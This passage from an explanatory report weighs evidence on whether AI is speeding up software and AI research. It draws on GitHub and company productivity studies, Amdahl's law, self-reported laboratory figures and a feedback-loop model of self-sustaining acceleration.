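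For some kinds of work, AI software will still need data from outside the laboratory, because synthetic data can replace the labour of writing tasks but can't supply answers that nobody knows. A model can write a thousand sales pitches overnight, and a second model can predict which is best, but developers can check that prediction only by seeing what customers buy. Similarly, a new drug has to be tested in patients over months or years.

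If an AI laboratory received no outside data or feedback for a year, its software efficiency would probably keep improving, but more slowly. Its AI might almost stop getting better at sales, management and patient care. This limits what an isolated laboratory could do, but it doesn't settle whether the laboratory's software could improve explosively.

The last column below covers the case where one supply stops completely for a year while the others continue. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

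| Input | Main suppliers | Time to add supply | Stock or flow | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months from existing factories, years from new ones | Stock if owned | Slows it; how much is disputed |
| Electricity | Utilities, generators on site | Under two years for a large site | Steady flow | Stops it at once |
| Money | Investors, customers | Weeks to months | Steady flow | Stops it if the laboratory rents its chips |
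| Staff | Universities, other companies | Months to hire, years to train | Stock | Slows it, less so once AI does the research |
| Tools | Software companies, volunteers | Already available | Stock | Hardly slows it |
| Ideas | Other laboratories, universities | Unpredictable | Flow | Slows it, possibly enough to end acceleration |
| Practice tasks | Start-ups, data companies, own staff | Days to months | Growing flow, partly replaceable by AI | Slows it |
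| Feedback from use | Customers, patients, markets | Days to years | Growing flow for broad abilities | Slows it slightly; nearly stops gains in some other fields |

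## What AI has done so far to the pace of software and AI research

AI systems have been writing large amounts of code for more than a year, so the arguments can now be compared with what has happened. If the economy-wide view is right, big gains in writing code should lead to smaller gains in finished software, because people still do the other work. If a software-only explosion is close, research at the leading laboratories should be speeding up as AI takes over more of it.

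### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a set of changes.

They matched each developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a contemporary who seemed to use no AI might have been using it privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool:

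| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

They also tracked four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data can't be used to tell which.

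Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, and may have adopted them just as they began a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted two tools that don't use AI, and found very small effects. Two other limits matter more. The study covers public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for their own use. Its adoption records also stop in December 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026.

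### Why one fast stage achieves so little

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours: 40 to write, 25 to review and 35 to test and release. AI then makes some of these stages ten times faster:

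| Stages that AI speeds up tenfold | Total hours | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Writing | 64 | 1.6 |
| Writing and reviewing | 41.5 | 2.4 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

Even if writing took no time at all, the feature would still take 60 hours, a speedup of less than 1.7.

The GitHub figures roughly fit this pattern. If writing code makes up about 36 per cent of the work, which is a believable share, then writing it 2.8 times as fast with nothing else changed would raise releases by 30 per cent.

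Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is only 0.25. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity between compute and research labour, which nobody has measured reliably.) In their model, if AI makes the output of one stage unlimited and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by at most

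(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* is the elasticity and *θ* is the percentage rise at the next stage when the earlier stage produces 1 per cent more. With *θ* at 0.5 and *σ* at 0.25, the limit is a gain of 26 per cent. With *σ* at 0.5 the expression becomes 1/(1 − *θ*), which is the limit in Amdahl's law, and output could double. The stages of software production therefore seem to depend on one another even more than Amdahl's law assumes.

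These results support the economy-wide view of what AI does while people remain essential, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens once people no longer are. In the worked example, speeding up the last stage raises the overall gain from 2.4 to 10, far more than speeding up either of the others did, so anyone extrapolating from the first two would badly underestimate the effect of the third. A software-only explosion depends on AI doing every stage of AI research, and no software company has yet automated every stage of its own work.

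### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

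At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase may have come from other changes at the company. When the researchers compared developers with one another in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 to 18 per cent, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

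By the end, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. AI can therefore write nine-tenths of a company's changes while output per developer rises by half, or at most doubles. When an AI laboratory announces what share of its code AI writes, readers can't infer from that share alone how much its output has risen.

The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

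Code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mainly by giving the reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss many defects and could not show whether the code was getting harder to maintain. They also regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use.

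Evidence from elsewhere on the burden of review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion.

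AI developers seem to be cutting back on human review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed by a person other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The public code may not be typical of these organisations' private code.

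A company can thus remove a human bottleneck by taking people out of the process. This makes rapid automation more plausible than Amdahl's law would suggest if the slow stages never changed. But taking people out could also delay work later if AI reviewers miss faults.

### What the laboratories report

An AI laboratory could see larger gains than an ordinary software company, since it has the newest models and its staff know them well. Unfortunately, most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves, which benefit when investors and customers think their models are powerful. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures, all of them self-reported:

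| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own speedup from AI | About 4-fold with the model Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude does with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
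| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models | 100-fold rise in the six months to July 2026 |

Several of these figures are less impressive than they look. Lines of code rose eightfold, but on GitHub they rose seventeenfold while releases rose by only 30 per cent. OpenAI's share of compute must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow a hundredfold, and it measures what the company spent on AI labour rather than what that labour achieved.

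The fourfold speedup is an opinion, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which are also opinions.

Anthropic's index of work that Claude "leads", the fourth row of the table, is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because it covers whole pieces of research, not just writing code. The index rose very fast, from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, but if Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the speedup could be larger. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index doesn't show whether Claude led the parts that mattered most. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress.

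Anthropic and OpenAI also publish tests of research skill. Their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making the code that trains a model run faster, but do much worse at complex debugging. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Making these choices is part of what researchers call taste, which some people expect AI to learn last. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while the Claude models of 2025 did so only half the time.

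Success on a short optimisation problem may not continue on a longer one. METR asked AI agents to speed up NanoGPT, a small language-model training program that volunteers compete to make faster. When humans did the work, each 1 per cent gain cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents' early gains were much cheaper, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This pattern comes from a single run by one agent, and people had already put a lot of work into NanoGPT, so few easy gains may have been left. Still, it is what one would expect if AI quickly finds the obvious improvements and then gets stuck.

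In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

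Ramez Naam, who had argued in 2010 that Intel and Google were already improving themselves without causing an intelligence explosion, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. If he is right, those results are a better guide to AI's effect on research than rising benchmark scores, because the tasks are closer to the company's actual work. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried about an explosion than Naam, also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Flat results don't rule out a speedup, though, since a model can save a researcher a lot of time on a task that it can't finish alone.

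### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to draw a conclusion from this evidence. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software-only explosion would require it.

Their model has several feedback loops:

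| Loop | How it works | Strength so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Each discovery makes the next one easier or harder to find | Too weak to sustain acceleration by itself |
| Capability | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms | Roughly half of what is needed |
| Running costs | AI finds cheaper ways to run models, so a laboratory can use more AI labour | Apparently weak, judging by NanoGPT |
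| Money | More capable AI earns more, which pays for chips and data | Unmeasured, and slower than the software loops |

The effects add up, so a laboratory might pass the threshold even if no loop is strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the capability loop. Its strength is the product of three quantities:

- the returns to research, *r*
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
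- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because they estimate software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the last quantity, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. They estimate a value of 6.5 from past models, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

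That leaves the effect of AI on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They calculate that each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to keep software improving at the same rate as ideas get harder to find, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. A doubling of software efficiency would then add 4.5 points and nearly double research effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they report, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little less than half. A gain of 15 per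 cent per point would have required staff to become about nine times as productive.

In what they present as a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. That conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Ho estimated for Epoch AI, and nothing else changes, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The staff estimates would then put Anthropic above it. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 per cent a point, below either threshold.

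Other errors mostly favour their conclusion. Engineering is only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort by less than fourfold. Laboratories also spend much more on running AI researchers than they did in 2024, so total research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year, which would make *r* lower and the threshold higher. The calculation also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

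The average may also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff 30 per cent more productive, and the next 8 brought them to four times their original productivity. Each of the later points would then have raised productivity by about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

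### What the capability trend can and can't show

If AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically, we might expect AI models to be improving faster, but Epoch AI's index shows little sign of this. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate of about 15 that Epoch AI had reported for April 2024 to the end of 2025. Over roughly the same time, AI went from writing a small part of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

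Progress did speed up earlier. The index has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double every seven months, and Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. But in January 2025 AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code, so AI-led research can hardly have caused a speed-up that began in 2024. New training methods, such as teaching models to reason step by step, are a more likely cause.

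Steady growth in the index is some evidence against an explosion already under way, but it doesn't isolate the effect of software, because compute has been growing too. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software that becomes three times as efficient each year should add about 7 points a year to the index, and training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year, should add another 9 or 10. The total is close to the actual trend. So on a fixed stock of chips, the same software progress might have raised the index less than half as fast.

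A slowdown in compute growth could also hide an acceleration in software progress. Suppose software progress sped up from threefold to ninefold a year, while the growth of training compute slowed from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold. The combined gain would be 13.5-fold a year both before and after, so the index would keep rising at the same rate. An outsider who saw only the index could not tell that software was now improving as much in one year as it used to in two.

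Researchers try to separate the two by estimating how much of the gain in capability more compute would have produced anyway, and crediting the rest to software. This works if better algorithms help equally at every scale, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they don't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which a laboratory needs more compute to benefit from them.

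Suppose *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 100. Capability is then 100 × 100, or 10,000. If the laboratory gets ten times the compute, capability rises to a million. A researcher who divides capability by compute would find that software efficiency had risen from 100 to 1,000, although nobody had invented anything. With the original compute, even a much better algorithm would have added nothing. Past data can therefore overstate what software would do on fixed hardware.

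Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about software. Laboratories knew their computers would keep growing, which may be why they found algorithms that work best at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that get more from the same machines, but they would have a strong reason if they could buy no more chips. University researchers, who have much less compute, already do some of this work. If many AI researchers did it, they might find improvements that could not be predicted from the past ten years of progress, or they might find that few such improvements exist.
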